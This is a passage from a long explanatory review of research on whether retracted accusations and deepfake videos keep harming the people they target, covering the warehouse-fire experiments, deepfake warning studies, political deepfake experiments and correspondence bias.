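| Kicked his dog hard in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 | 4.40 |
| Cut down his neighbours' beloved tree | 0.69 | None (0.08 higher, not significant) | 5.60 |

Only the experiment with the dog showed a statistically clear effect. Pooling the three experiments gave an average loss of 0.13, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.35 to a gain of 0.09. Mickelberg and colleagues also tested whether the effects in the other two experiments were small enough to ignore, but could not show that they were. They fairly describe the evidence as mixed.

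But the first two rows are more alike than the labels "significant" and "not significant" imply, because in both, about a fifth of the damage remained after the retraction. The accusation about the dog initially did twice as much damage, so the remaining fifth was large enough for a study of this size to detect. The tree case doesn't fit this pattern. Still, the dispute may be partly about whether the experiments were big enough to detect a small leftover effect, and the null results don't prove that people forgive completely.

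Experiments on politicians have found clearer effects. In a 2016 study, the political scientist Emily Thorson told participants that a fictional candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon, and then corrected the claim. Participants still rated the candidate lower than did people who had never heard the claim. Thorson called this a "belief echo," meaning that a false claim keeps affecting how people feel about someone after they have stopped believing it. According to Mickelberg and colleagues, the effect appeared only when the candidate belonged to the party the participant opposed.

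The largest study of this kind is *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024). The researchers invented a large set of candidates, most with no party indicated, and showed American participants a short biography and two mock social media posts for each. The posts were either an accusation of misconduct followed by a factual refutation, an accusation followed by something irrelevant, or two harmless posts. Every participant saw all three kinds, so the researchers could compare how the same person rated cleared candidates and candidates nobody had accused.

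Participants viewed cleared candidates less favorably. Immediately after the posts, the difference was 0.56 standard deviations in the first experiment, with 437 people, and 0.50 in the second, with 517. It fell to 0.27 in both after 20 to 30 minutes and was still 0.27 among the roughly 400 people who returned two days later. These standard deviations measure how much the gap varied between participants, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with those from the warehouse fire. Participants were also less likely to pick the cleared candidate when choosing between two, although this effect was smaller.

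Cohen and colleagues then looked only at cases where participants correctly recognised both the accusation and the refutation in a memory test. The ratings were still lower, by 0.34 standard deviations after two days. This is evidence against the simplest version of the retrieval account, though the earlier reservation also applies, because recognising a refutation in a test is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

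The effect was larger among people who were younger, relied more on their feelings or knew less about digital media, but political orientation made no difference.

### Does an accusation last because it fits?

Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that these findings might be compatible. In the fire story, the false claim explains everything else, but people can discard a slap from a list of neutral facts without leaving the other facts unexplained. A claim that a politician from the other party is crooked may last because it fits what people already think of that party. In another of their experiments, a false diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression still affected how people judged a patient after it was retracted, which they think happened because it fitted an existing prejudice.

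If this sensible idea is right, we can use it to predict which deepfakes will do lasting harm. Someone who already thought Eiswert was a racist would find it harder to disregard the clip than someone who had always liked him. The clearest example would be people who treat a fake as a fair guess at what someone thinks.

The evidence that an accusation lasts because it explains other facts about the person is weaker than it looks. Adding such facts had no detectable effect in the 2024 experiments. In the 2025 experiments, a separate group rated how well each clue explained the accusation. The accusation of felling a tree had the best-fitting clue but no detectable effect after it was retracted, while the accusation of kicking a dog had the worst-fitting clue and the only clear lasting effect. Three accusations are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect the opposite pattern if the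 theory were right.

*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) is also relevant, though the study was designed for another purpose. In its second experiment, some people read about the warehouse fire and others about a van that crashed on its way back from a music festival. The van story falsely claimed that the driver had been drinking, an accusation against a person that explains the crash very well. Yet after a plain correction, only 22% of readers both acknowledged the correction and still blamed drink in at least one answer. The equivalent figure for the fire was 65%. Each group had only about 20 people, so these percentages are rough, but the gap is large.

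People may find it easy to think of other reasons why a van might crash, such as tiredness, rain or another driver, but hard to explain oily smoke and explosions without paint and gas. If so, whether a claim lasts depends on how hard it is to replace, and even one that fits the facts may not last if there are many other explanations.

The idea that accusations last when they fit people's prejudices explains the findings somewhat better. Thorson's result supports it directly, because the damage depended on party. But Ecker and Rodricks gave their fictitious student a name implying a cultural background that people stereotypically associate with domestic violence, and the retraction still worked. Cohen and colleagues found lasting damage to candidates whose party was mostly unknown. That could still fit the idea if voters suspect all politicians of misconduct, but one could say something similar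 about nearly any accusation that lasted. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to measure how plausible people find the accusation against that particular person before they hear it, then see whether this predicts what remains after the retraction.

Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that a retracted accusation usually does much less damage than an unretracted one, but sometimes still does a little. The leftover effect is easier to find in large within-subject studies and when the original accusation was very damaging, as with a clip of a principal insulting Black and Jewish families.

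### What makes a retraction stronger

The best-supported way to strengthen a retraction is to give people another explanation. In the second of their 1993 experiments, Johnson and Seifert had 81 students read the fire story. Some read only that the closet had been empty, while others also read that firefighters had found evidence of arson, including petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums. Students who got only the bare correction gave an average of 4.14 answers based on the paint and gas, hardly fewer than the 4.32 from students who read no correction. Those who also read the arson evidence gave 2.60, close to the 2.10 from students who had read about arson and never about the paint.

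In the arson group, 75% of people remembered the correction, against 95% in the bare-correction group. The new explanation therefore helped even though the correction was less memorable, which is some support for the model-updating account. Students in the arson group had stopped using the false claim to explain things, but they still mentioned paint or gas 3.25 times on average across the memory tests, almost as often as everyone else who had read about them.

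Warning people about the continued influence effect also helps somewhat. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who first read a detailed account of the effect relied less on the false information, though they still relied on it to some extent. Such a warning seems unlikely to help someone like Eiswert much, because his neighbours would not have read one before opening Instagram.

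Walter and Tukachinsky also found in their meta-analysis that corrections work better when they are coherent, fit the audience's worldview, and come from the source of the falsehood. They work worse when people heard the falsehood from a credible source, encountered it many times, or waited a long time for the correction. Pikesville was close to the worst case. People thought they were hearing the principal's own voice, the clip circulated on social media for three months, and Darien, who could have corrected it with the most authority, entered a plea that let him avoid admitting he had made it.

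Attacking the credibility of whoever made the claim may also help. People give less weight to an eyewitness when they learn that the witness had a long-standing grudge against the suspect, and inadmissible evidence sways mock jurors less when they have reason to suspect the motives of whoever introduced it. But in the waterworks experiment, this approach worked only if people knew about the source beforehand, and in earlier work by the same group, even that did not eliminate the effect.

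Finally, a correction can explain why the falsehood was told, though this may not make the correction more effective. A bare denial leaves people wondering why anyone would have made the claim, and they may suspect it was partly true. In their first experiment, Connor Desai and Reimers gave 365 Americans the fire story as a series of tweets. One group read no correction. A second read that there had been no paint or gas, a third that someone had reported them by mistake, and a fourth that someone had lied. People who read no correction blamed the paint and gas about three times as often as people in each of the other groups. The three corrected groups did not differ detectably, and between 23% and 28% of each acknowledged the correction but still blamed the paint and gas.

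The second experiment, with 158 people, gave the same result for both the fire and the van crash. Every group read the false claim, so the study can't show how much the claim still influenced people after the retraction. But it is reasonably good evidence that, in stories of this kind, telling people that someone lied adds nothing to telling them the claim isn't true.

Connor Desai and Reimers describe an earlier experiment by Green and Donahue in which readers of a false report learned either that its author had made it up or that there had been a mix-up. Readers thought worse of the author who had lied, but they went on believing the story to the same degree in both cases. Exposing the culprit may therefore not be enough to clear a victim.

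### What happens if the correction names the maker

Naming the maker of a deepfake therefore seems useless at first. "Dazhon Darien made this recording to get back at the principal" explains why somebody lied, and that sort of explanation made no difference in Connor Desai and Reimers's experiments.

Telling people that someone lied about the paint, however, doesn't explain why the warehouse exploded and burned down. With a deepfake, the main thing to explain is the recording. A person who hears only "that wasn't him" still has a clip in which a voice exactly like Eiswert's says terrible things, and the most natural explanation is that Eiswert said them. If she learns that an athletic director with a failing career at the school cloned the voice from a private conversation, she has a complete alternative explanation for the clip, much like the petrol-soaked rags in the warehouse story.

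So a correction that names the maker should work better than one that only says the material is fake, provided it also explains how and why the person made it. A name alone would probably do less, because most parents at Pikesville High could not have guessed why the athletic director would want to ruin the principal. A correction without his motive would have left them wondering why he did it. None of the experiments above tested this kind of correction, so this is a prediction from the theory. The experiments on deepfake warnings in the next section come closer to testing it.

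Even a full account of how the recording was made explains only the recording. Suppose a father had wondered for a year why the school kept suspending his son, and the clip seemed to show that the principal dislikes children like his. He can accept what the police say about Darien and still have no other explanation for the suspensions, so he may well go on believing that the principal dislikes children like his son. To help Eiswert with this parent, the school would have to talk about the suspensions.

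Green and Donahue's result also suggests that a correction may lead people to despise Darien without thinking any better of Eiswert, because one judgment can change without the other. A researcher who measured only anger at Darien could easily conclude that the correction had worked.

Identifying the maker also takes time. Eiswert suspected Darien from the first day, but a school can't responsibly tell parents that a member of staff committed a crime just because the man he allegedly framed thinks so. By the time anyone can name the maker with confidence, it is probably too late for discrediting him to help much. An alternative explanation might still help then. In Johnson and Seifert's experiment, the arson evidence worked even though it came near the end of the story, after the correction. But that delay was only a few pages, and the evidence might not work as well after three months.

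In many cases, such as the adverts that impersonate Dr Marquis, the victim can't name the culprit. But he can still say that criminals copy well-known doctors to sell supplements, which explains why the adverts exist, why they look like him and why he would be chosen. The fire experiments show that people need a cause that fits the facts, and a type of culprit may work nearly as well as a name.

Whoever writes the correction also has to decide how much of the accusation to repeat. People who read about arson still mentioned the paint, and the 2019 experiment raises the possibility that a denial can give the idea to people who had never heard it. The evidence for this is disputed, and people who have already heard the clip need to know which clip the correction is about. But if a school writes to every family and quotes the insults in order to deny them, some families will learn about the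 insults for the first time.

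## What viewers conclude after being told that a video is fake

In most experiments on retracted accusations, participants read a claim that somebody else had made about the accused. Deepfakes are often nastier, because the accused appears to confess. Eiswert's neighbours, for example, heard what sounded like Eiswert himself. A few researchers have tested how much of that impression remains after viewers learn that the confession is fake. Much of it does, though odd features of the experiments make the amount hard to estimate.

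### A bribe and a burger

For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made their own deepfakes because most earlier studies had reused a satirical clip that participants might already have seen. Earlier researchers had also compared warned viewers only with unwarned ones, which can show that a warning helps but not how much of the deepfake's influence remains.

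For their first two experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky invented a local government official called John Carter. In a one-minute clip made to look secretly filmed in a bar, Carter admits to taking a bribe. An actor performed the scene, and the researchers swapped in another actor's face to make the deepfake. In a control version of the genuine recording, noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

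Participants then answered "Do you think John Carter is guilty of a crime?" on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The midpoint, 0, meant "impossible to say", which is the right answer for someone who knows the video is fake and has no other evidence. They used the same scale to say whether they thought the video was a deepfake, and explained both answers in their own words.

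The first experiment, in November 2022, had 175 American participants. Before watching the deepfake, 75 of them read a warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" and a short explanation of the term. The other 100 watched the control clip without a warning. Warned viewers gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. They also rated him less suitable for public office, averaging 1.45 against the control group's 0.13 on a scale where higher numbers meant less suitable. Only 10 of the 75 gave the warning as their sole reason for answering "not guilty" or "impossible to say".

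Everyone who watched the deepfake in that experiment had been warned, so it couldn't show how much the warning had helped. The second experiment, in April 2023, added viewers who weren't warned. Clark and Lewandowsky divided 275 Americans into seven groups of 34 to 48 people. Six groups watched either the genuine video or the deepfake, and received either no warning, the specific warning above, or a general one that said only "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" and explained the term. The seventh was a control group, whose average guilt rating was −0.29.

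| Average rating (−3 to +3) | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter is guilty (deepfake) | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Carter is guilty (genuine video) | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| The video is fake (deepfake) | 0.27 | 0.18 | 1.88 |
| The video is fake (genuine video) | 0.33 | −0.18 | 0.97 |

The specific warning lowered the guilt rating for the deepfake from 2.14 to 0.62. The control group's rating was −0.29, so the video raised guilt by 2.43 points without the warning and by 0.91 points with it. About 37% of the video's effect remained after the warning.

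That figure is rough, because only 34 people watched the deepfake with the specific warning. Judging by the published test statistic, the remaining effect could be from about 0.2 to 1.6 points, or between a tenth and two-thirds of the original. Of the 34 warned viewers, 16 concluded from the video that Carter was guilty, compared with 32 of the 37 unwarned ones. So the warning worked on some people and did very little for others, rather than leaving everybody a little suspicious.

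The third experiment, in September 2024, used a more trivial offence. In the video, Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, apologises to her followers for two minutes because somebody saw her eating a burger. This time the researchers generated the deepfake from scratch, after training a model on a three-minute recording of the actor telling an unrelated story. The experiment tested whether its 223 British participants believed that somebody had seen Palmer with the burger.

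The 50 people who read the specific warning and then watched the deepfake averaged 1.04, including any who didn't believe the warning. People who watched the genuine version without a warning averaged 2.00. Of the 50 who were warned, 28 still believed the story because of the video, compared with 49 of the 56 who saw the same deepfake without a warning. This experiment had no control group, so we can't convert the 1.04 into a share of the video's effect. Some people would probably have said "maybe yes" without watching anything, because asking whether somebody saw a vegan eating a burger suggests that somebody did.

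### Viewers who accepted that it was fake

Some warned viewers didn't believe the warning, much as many readers in Pikesville didn't believe the union. The more interesting group accepted that the video was fake but still based their judgments on it.

Many viewers who believed the video was fake still relied on it. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers believed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the second, 21 of the 47 who believed it was a deepfake did the same, counting people who had seen either kind of warning. In the burger experiment, the figure was 15 of 30. Across the three experiments, that makes 64 of 129 people, or about half. In the control groups, where the slot machine hid the confession, only 12 of 100 and 5 of 48 thought the clip showed that Carter was guilty.

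This is the most striking result in the paper, but it deserves some suspicion because Clark and Lewandowsky grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together when they sorted people's answers. Someone who thought the video was "maybe" a deepfake could therefore count as having accepted that it was. It would not be irrational for that person to also think Carter was "maybe" guilty, since they were unsure whether the video was real. The paper doesn't separate these people from the ones who were sure it was fake.

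The attention check may also have inflated the effect. To stay in the bribery experiments, people who watched the confession had to say where Carter had hidden the money. The answer, Jersey, comes in the last few seconds of the video. The researchers excluded 29 people from the first experiment and 49 from the second for failing the check. This is a reasonable way to remove people who weren't watching, but anyone who sensibly stopped listening after being told the video was a deepfake was also likely to fail. The remaining sample would then be weighted toward people who followed the confession closely despite the warning.

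Another problem, which Clark and Lewandowsky discuss themselves, is that John Carter doesn't exist. No fact outside the story settles whether he took the money, and participants had little besides the clip to go on. Film viewers are used to judging characters by what they do on screen, even though they know the events are acted. Some participants may likewise have treated the confession as part of the plot and answered accordingly. We would then learn how people follow stories, but very little about how they would treat a real person.

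Clark and Lewandowsky point out that none of the written explanations suggested this kind of confusion, and that participants discussed the video as evidence. This is some evidence against it, but people often can't say which frame of mind they were in. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out this confusion, a caveat that appears in the published abstract but not in the abstract of the earlier preprint, *Seeing is Believing*.

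A cleaner experiment would use a person the participants already knew, or at least ask them what they thought the story was. Until someone runs one, the 37% is a better estimate of how far a clear, prominent warning falls short in a laboratory than of the share of Pikesville residents who would still condemn Eiswert.

Most of the people who accepted that the video was fake said they could see something wrong with it. In the second experiment, 20 of the 28 who had accepted the specific warning mentioned some feature of the video, while 12 mentioned the warning. Yet without a warning, viewers rated the deepfake and the genuine clip almost identically for fakeness (0.27 and 0.33). They apparently needed the warning to look for flaws, but then relied more on the flaws than on the warning. This is a problem for anyone impersonated with a better tool than the face-swapping software of 2022, because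 when there are no flaws to find, viewers have only the warning, and many don't seem to give it much weight on its own.

### A reminder, and a false alarm

The general warning did not make people more likely to think the deepfake was fake, but it lowered their guilt ratings to 0.73, nearly as far as the specific warning did (0.62). By the same calculation as before, about 42% of the video's effect remained after the general warning.

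The specific warning raised viewers' belief that the clip was fake by 1.7 points more than the general one, but lowered their ratings of Carter's guilt by only about a tenth of a point more. This couldn't happen if guilt ratings depended only on whether people thought the video was real. The groups were small, though, and the true difference in guilt ratings could be much larger. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that reminding people about deepfakes makes them less certain about video in general. A viewer who thinks the clip looks real can still doubt it enough to lower their judgment of Carter's guilt from "probably" to "maybe."

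A general warning could help someone in Eiswert's position, but it also helps the guilty. It reduced the guilt rating for the genuine confession from 2.18 to 1.49, which is why Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using such warnings at all.

The researchers also put the specific warning on the genuine video, which told viewers that a real recording was fake. In the bribery experiment, this partly worked. Viewers gave an average of 0.97 when asked whether the genuine clip was a deepfake, and rated Carter's guilt at 1.29. Measured against the control group, the false warning removed about 36% of the genuine video's effect, while the same warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's. Viewers were evidently influenced by what they saw as well as by the warning. Of the 38 people in this group, 25 still thought the genuine recording showed that Carter was guilty.

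People who read that the vegan influencer's genuine video was a deepfake mostly didn't believe it. They averaged −0.39 on whether it was fake, hardly different from the −0.60 of people who had read nothing. They also gave lower ratings of whether Palmer had been caught (1.56 compared with 2.00), but the difference was not statistically significant. It is unclear why the results differ between the two videos. A two-minute clip filmed straight to camera in a bright kitchen gives viewers much more to inspect than a murky one-minute clip from a bar, and the studies were run in different countries and years.

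### The politician and the false witness

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, have since run much larger experiments, with 1,250 British participants in each, and report them in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. Viewers judged a politician whom a fake witness had accused in a video. The politician wasn't in the video, so the experiments didn't test whether audiences blame the person impersonated.

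Participants first read about a hit-and-run crash that left a woman with fractured ribs, a dislocated shoulder and a head injury. The briefing included a statement from a fictional local politician, Christian Whittaker, complaining about the state of the road. Four-fifths then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast saying she saw that Whittaker was the driver. Half of these viewers first saw a warning on screen for at least five seconds. It said that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore "likely to be false". The remaining fifth saw no video.

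Warned viewers thought Whittaker less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but in both experiments they still thought him clearly guiltier than people who had never seen the clip did. This finding is more reliable than the one about John Carter because each group had about 250 people. The warning was also blunter, since it told people that the accusation itself was probably untrue.

In the first experiment, the researchers also tested whether a warning works better when viewers have another reason to distrust the speaker, by giving the witness either a British or an Indian accent. The British participants found the Indian accent more credible, contrary to what earlier research suggested, and thought Whittaker guiltier after hearing it. Spearing and colleagues suspect that people notice the unnatural parts of an AI voice more easily in an accent they know well, but the evidence for this is weak.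 Among unwarned viewers, the more fake the video seemed, the less guilty they thought Whittaker, but the link was clear only with the British accent (a correlation of −0.24, against −0.10 with the Indian one).

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with convictions for fraud. Viewers who heard the second introduction trusted the witness less and thought Whittaker less guilty. But even with both this introduction and the warning, the deepfake's effect on perceived guilt was still about half of what it was with the respected doctor and no warning. The warning also reduced perceived guilt by less when the witness was a fraudster, presumably because viewers had already discounted some of what the witness said.

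So much remaining blame is surprising, because people in several earlier experiments completely forgave an accused person once the accusation was withdrawn. Spearing and colleagues think the results differ because the earlier participants were forming a general impression of someone, whereas these participants had a crash to explain, and without Whittaker they had no driver to blame. If they are right, a fake that names a culprit for a known event should be harder to undo than one that only makes somebody look unpleasant.

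The paper didn't ask viewers what they thought of the woman whose face and voice the fake used. If she were real, Whittaker's supporters might well phone her in anger about a lie she never told. The fraudster voiceover would then make things worse, because it defends the politician by attacking another victim. Spearing and colleagues recognise this danger and don't recommend the tactic. They also suggest testing a warning that discredits the maker instead, which would be much fairer. The petrol-soaked rags in the warehouse experiments give some reason to think it might work.

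### Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma

Experiments on real politicians avoid the problem with fictional characters because participants already know the politician and have an opinion of them. The most ambitious is *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers, Toni van der Meer, Marina Tulin and Tom Dobber, in *Communication Research*. Petrova describes how they ran it in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026).

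In 2021 the researchers recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some watched a genuine political address, and others watched a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic speaker of the House of Representatives, sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol that January. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivering an anti-immigrant monologue. Participants answered questions at the start, after two days and after five days.

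Most viewers were suspicious of the deepfakes. In both countries, people found them far less believable than the genuine speeches, which isn't surprising given the words attributed to Pelosi. But their opinion of both politicians fell anyway. Americans who saw the clip twice thought even worse of Pelosi, although the second viewing didn't make them believe it any more. Their views on the riot didn't change. By the final survey, the ill feeling towards both politicians had largely faded. Petrova gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so it's hard to say whether the initial drop was big enough to matter in a campaign.

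The researchers also tested two remedies. General advice on spotting fabricated news, read before the video, made almost no difference. A point-by-point fact-check of the false statements, read right after the video, made people believe the clip even less but did not repair their opinion of the politician, and opinions of Pelosi improved more with time than with the fact-check.

This makes sense if the damage didn't come from viewers believing the video. A fact-check corrects belief, and most viewers barely believed the video to begin with. But they had still watched a politician they knew say something repellent for a minute or so, and a list of corrected claims doesn't address that.

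The damage was greatest among people who had supported the politician beforehand. Emily Thorson found the reverse with a false claim about a fictional candidate. The claim kept hurting the candidate after it was corrected, but only among people from the opposing party. The most likely reason for the difference is that Americans who dislike Pelosi had already rated her so low that a deepfake couldn't push their ratings much lower, whereas nobody had a prior dislike of the invented candidate. If that's right, fakes are most likely to hurt people with a good reputation and an audience that likes them, which describes Dr Marquis and most headteachers fairly well.

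The same fading may not happen for someone like Eiswert, though. Participants had known of Pelosi for years and had plenty of other information about her to weigh against a strange clip. Many people who heard the Pikesville recording had not known of Eiswert before that day. Participants also saw the deepfake only once or twice, while an angry community may replay a clip for weeks.

It is also unclear what participants meant when they said they didn't believe the video. In an earlier study, *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) showed Americans one of three deepfakes of Pelosi and asked them to write down their thoughts. In one, she says that Republicans and Democrats should come closer together, which she might plausibly say. In the others, she attacks her own party or praises her opponents.

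Of the 601 people who answered, those who distrusted the plausible clip mostly thought that Pelosi was insincere, not that the footage was fake. With the implausible clips, people doubted the footage too. A low credibility score can therefore mean either that viewers doubt the video or that they blame the person in it. Nobody had warned these viewers, but the finding is a problem for any researcher who wants to show that people blame someone for a video they know to be fake. If Pelosi's critics mark a clip as "not credible" because they think she is a liar, they would naturally think badly of her too. The objection is weaker against the experiment with the riot speech, because the speech was so out of character that many viewers probably doubted the footage as well.

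### How common the harm is

Older experiments also show reputational damage. Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020), in *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes?*, showed 278 people a deepfake of a politician saying something disrespectful and found that attitudes could shift, especially when the clip was aimed at a particular group. Hughes, Fried and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people’s attitudes and intentions*, ran seven experiments with 2,558 people in all. The deepfakes changed what participants said about the person shown, their more automatic reactions to that person, and how they intended to behave.

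The evidence is limited. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review by Ching, Twomey and colleagues, found 22 peer-reviewed papers up to April 2024 that used experiments or surveys to study the effects of deepfakes. It describes two that showed worse attitudes towards the politicians depicted, one of them even though viewers didn't think the deepfake was credible. Most of the other papers measured something else, such as whether people would share the clip, so the review doesn't show that deepfakes harm their targets in two cases out of 22.

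*The harm of deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2025), a larger review of 28 papers, covers psychological harms more broadly but adds little evidence of damage to the person shown. It lists three experiments under shifts in attitude. Two are the Dobber and Hughes experiments, and the main result it gives for the third concerns people's willingness to share news stories. Few researchers have looked for damage to the person shown, but those who did generally found some.

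Ching and colleagues also found that every paper in their review measured effects only immediately after people had watched the deepfake. The last two surveys in the experiment on Pelosi and Buma, which showed the damage fading, are therefore the best evidence available on how long it lasts. But a single experiment with two politicians and two absurd speeches is limited support for a conclusion.

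### Is a video worse than a paragraph?

Some of this harm might come from the false claim itself, not the deepfake. If a newspaper falsely reported that Pelosi had praised the rioters, her supporters would think less of her too. To find out whether the video adds to the harm, researchers have to give another group the same falsehood in writing.

Ching and colleagues found only six papers that compared deepfakes with other kinds of misinformation. In four of them, the deepfake had no advantage over text. Two of these four measured false memories, and two measured whether people found the message credible. In the remaining two papers, mentioned earlier, people found the deepfake more vivid and credible.

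Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) agree with the majority in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. They made new deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor, so the quality was presumably decent, and found the videos about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio.

*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* tested political deepfakes on 443 people in Ireland, using videos that a first-year undergraduate had made quickly with tools anyone could find online. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text* that the videos lowered people's willingness to vote for the politicians they targeted, but didn't consistently do more damage than the same falsehoods in writing.

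On present evidence, most of the immediate harm comes from the false claim rather than the video. Older research on written accusations therefore probably applies to deepfakes better than one might have feared. This is mildly reassuring about the technology, but it doesn't help the victim, who is slandered with or without a video.

The comparisons between deepfakes and text deal with first impressions, so they leave open whether the impression left by a face and a voice withstands a correction better than one left by a written sentence. That question matters most to somebody trying to clear their name, and researchers could test it fairly easily by putting the same warning on a deepfake and on a written quotation. Many of the deepfakes were also poor. Ching and colleagues describe some of the clips they could view as quite low quality, and found that only four of the 20 experimental studies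 in their review had checked whether participants found the deepfake believable as a test of its quality. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the finding that crude deepfakes do no better than text tells us little about how convincing ones would do.

### Smiles and scowls

All of these deepfakes made somebody look bad. A small experiment on faces suggests that a warning may work differently on one that makes somebody look good.

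In *Deepfake smiles matter less* (2023), Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues showed 30 people in Berlin photographs of strangers with smiling, angry or neutral expressions. The word "REAL" or "FAKE" appeared for half a second before each face. All the photographs were real, and each face was labelled "REAL" for some participants and "FAKE" for others, so any difference had to come from what participants believed about the picture. Participants rated how positive or negative each expression was while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity.

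Participants rated a smile as less positive when they thought it was fake, and took longer to decide. In the first third of a second, only smiles they thought were real produced the brain's usual electrical responses that distinguish an emotional face from a neutral one. A later signal, which reflects more deliberate evaluation, was stronger for smiles they thought were fake.

Angry faces, however, had their usual effect whether or not participants thought they were fake. Eiserbeck and colleagues had predicted something like this. In earlier studies, unflattering information about a person shaped people's impressions even when they didn't trust the source, but they sometimes discounted flattering information from such a source.

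If this holds for videos, calling one fake does more to undo a good impression than a bad one. The warning might spoil an advert in which Dr Marquis smiles at a bottle of supplements, but do much less to weaken the effect of a clip in which a principal sneers at children. That would suit Marquis, since the warning would put off customers who might otherwise come looking for him, but it wouldn't suit Eiswert.

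But that experiment differs greatly from either man's case. The participants were mostly young women, they saw each stranger's face for less than a second, and they rated the expression rather than the person. Nobody has yet put the same warning on a flattering deepfake and a damaging deepfake of one real person and asked viewers a week later what they think of him.

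## Why the person shown is faulted and the maker is not

About half of the viewers who accepted that a confession was a deepfake still relied on it when judging the person who seemed to confess. Psychologists found a similar effect in the 1960s using essays about Fidel Castro.

### The Castro essays

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short, mediocre essay on Castro's Cuba that either defended or attacked Castro. The students were told it was another student's exam answer. Some saw an exam question that let the writer pick a side, and others saw one that told him which side to argue. They all then estimated the writer's true attitude by answering ten questions about Cuba as they thought he would. Scores could range from 10, the most opposed to Castro, to 70, the most in favour.

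When the writer had chosen his side, readers rated his attitude toward Castro at 59.6 if the essay was for Castro and 17.4 if it was against. When the exam question had assigned his side, the ratings were 44.1 and 22.9. The gap fell by about half, from 42 points to 21, but it should have nearly disappeared, because an assigned essay is very weak evidence of what its writer thinks.

Psychologists now call this correspondence bias, the tendency to read people's beliefs or character from their behaviour even when the situation explains it. Jones and Harris worried that some students hadn't understood or believed the set-up, so they ran a second experiment about a college debater whose team adviser had told him which side to take. Participants clearly understood that he had little choice, since they rated his freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Again, about half of the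 gap remained. Some participants had first written a one-sided speech on instruction. This ought to have reminded them how little such a speech shows about its writer's beliefs, but it made no systematic difference.

In a third experiment, students listened to a tape of a man speaking for or against racial segregation. They heard the experimenter give him a list of ready-made arguments and, in some versions, tell him which side to take. They still treated the speech as evidence of his opinions.

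The basic finding has held up. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the large Many Labs 2 project's successful 2018 replication of a later essay study.

The averages don't show how much readers of the assigned pro-Castro essay disagreed, which was far more than in any other group. Some took the essay almost at face value and others ignored it almost completely, much as some warned viewers disregarded John Carter's confession and others did not. These readers may also have relied on their own opinions of Castro, although the groups had only ten and seven people.

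### The essay writer did write the essay

Jones and Harris suggested two explanations for their result, and in both the readers' reasoning is sensible. Readers may have thought the writer was freer than he seemed, since a debater who hated the assignment could have quit the team. Or they may have taken the essay as a sign of what he knew, because someone who can produce arguments for Castro on demand has probably thought about them before.

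But neither applies to Eiswert. He didn't agree to make a recording, choose the words or read them aloud, so anyone who knows the clip is fake has no behaviour of his to interpret. The essay experiments show that people make too little allowance for pressure on someone who acted. Because they didn't test what people conclude about someone who did nothing, they aren't proof that audiences blame the victims of deepfakes. In the first experiment, readers liked the writers who had no choice slightly better, perhaps out of sympathy, but this didn't happen in the second.

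A different finding, which psychologists call spontaneous trait transference, may fit deepfakes better. If you tell a friend that your neighbour is cruel to his dog, your friend may come to think of you as a little cruel. This makes no sense as a judgment about you, so it looks more like an association between cruelty and whoever is in front of the listener. *Spontaneous Trait Transference to Familiar Communicators*, by Carlston and Skowronski, reports three studies in which this happened even when the audience already knew the speaker.

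On this account, a clip of a principal insulting children would connect him with racism in the viewer's mind, whoever wrote the script. The account would also explain why the fact-check of the Pelosi deepfake reduced belief in the clip without repairing her reputation, since a correction can remove the reason for a conclusion but not an association that never depended on a reason. If the account is right, viewers should also, oddly, associate some of the racism with people who share the clip to condemn it.

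This is speculative, because speakers in the trait studies actually said the words that listeners heard, and nobody seems to have tested for the effect with a clip that viewers knew was fake.

### The maker is out of sight

If viewers attach a bad impression to the person they see, the maker of a deepfake avoids it, because the only face and voice shown are someone else's. Even a careful viewer who wants to blame the maker usually doesn't know who that is.

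Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked at who was responsible in the 962 cases then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. In about 90 of them (9.4%), nobody knew who had developed the system or who had used it. About 80% of these cases involved deepfakes, most of them shared anonymously on social media. Richards and colleagues partly blame the platforms, which let people post under pseudonyms without saying where a clip came from.

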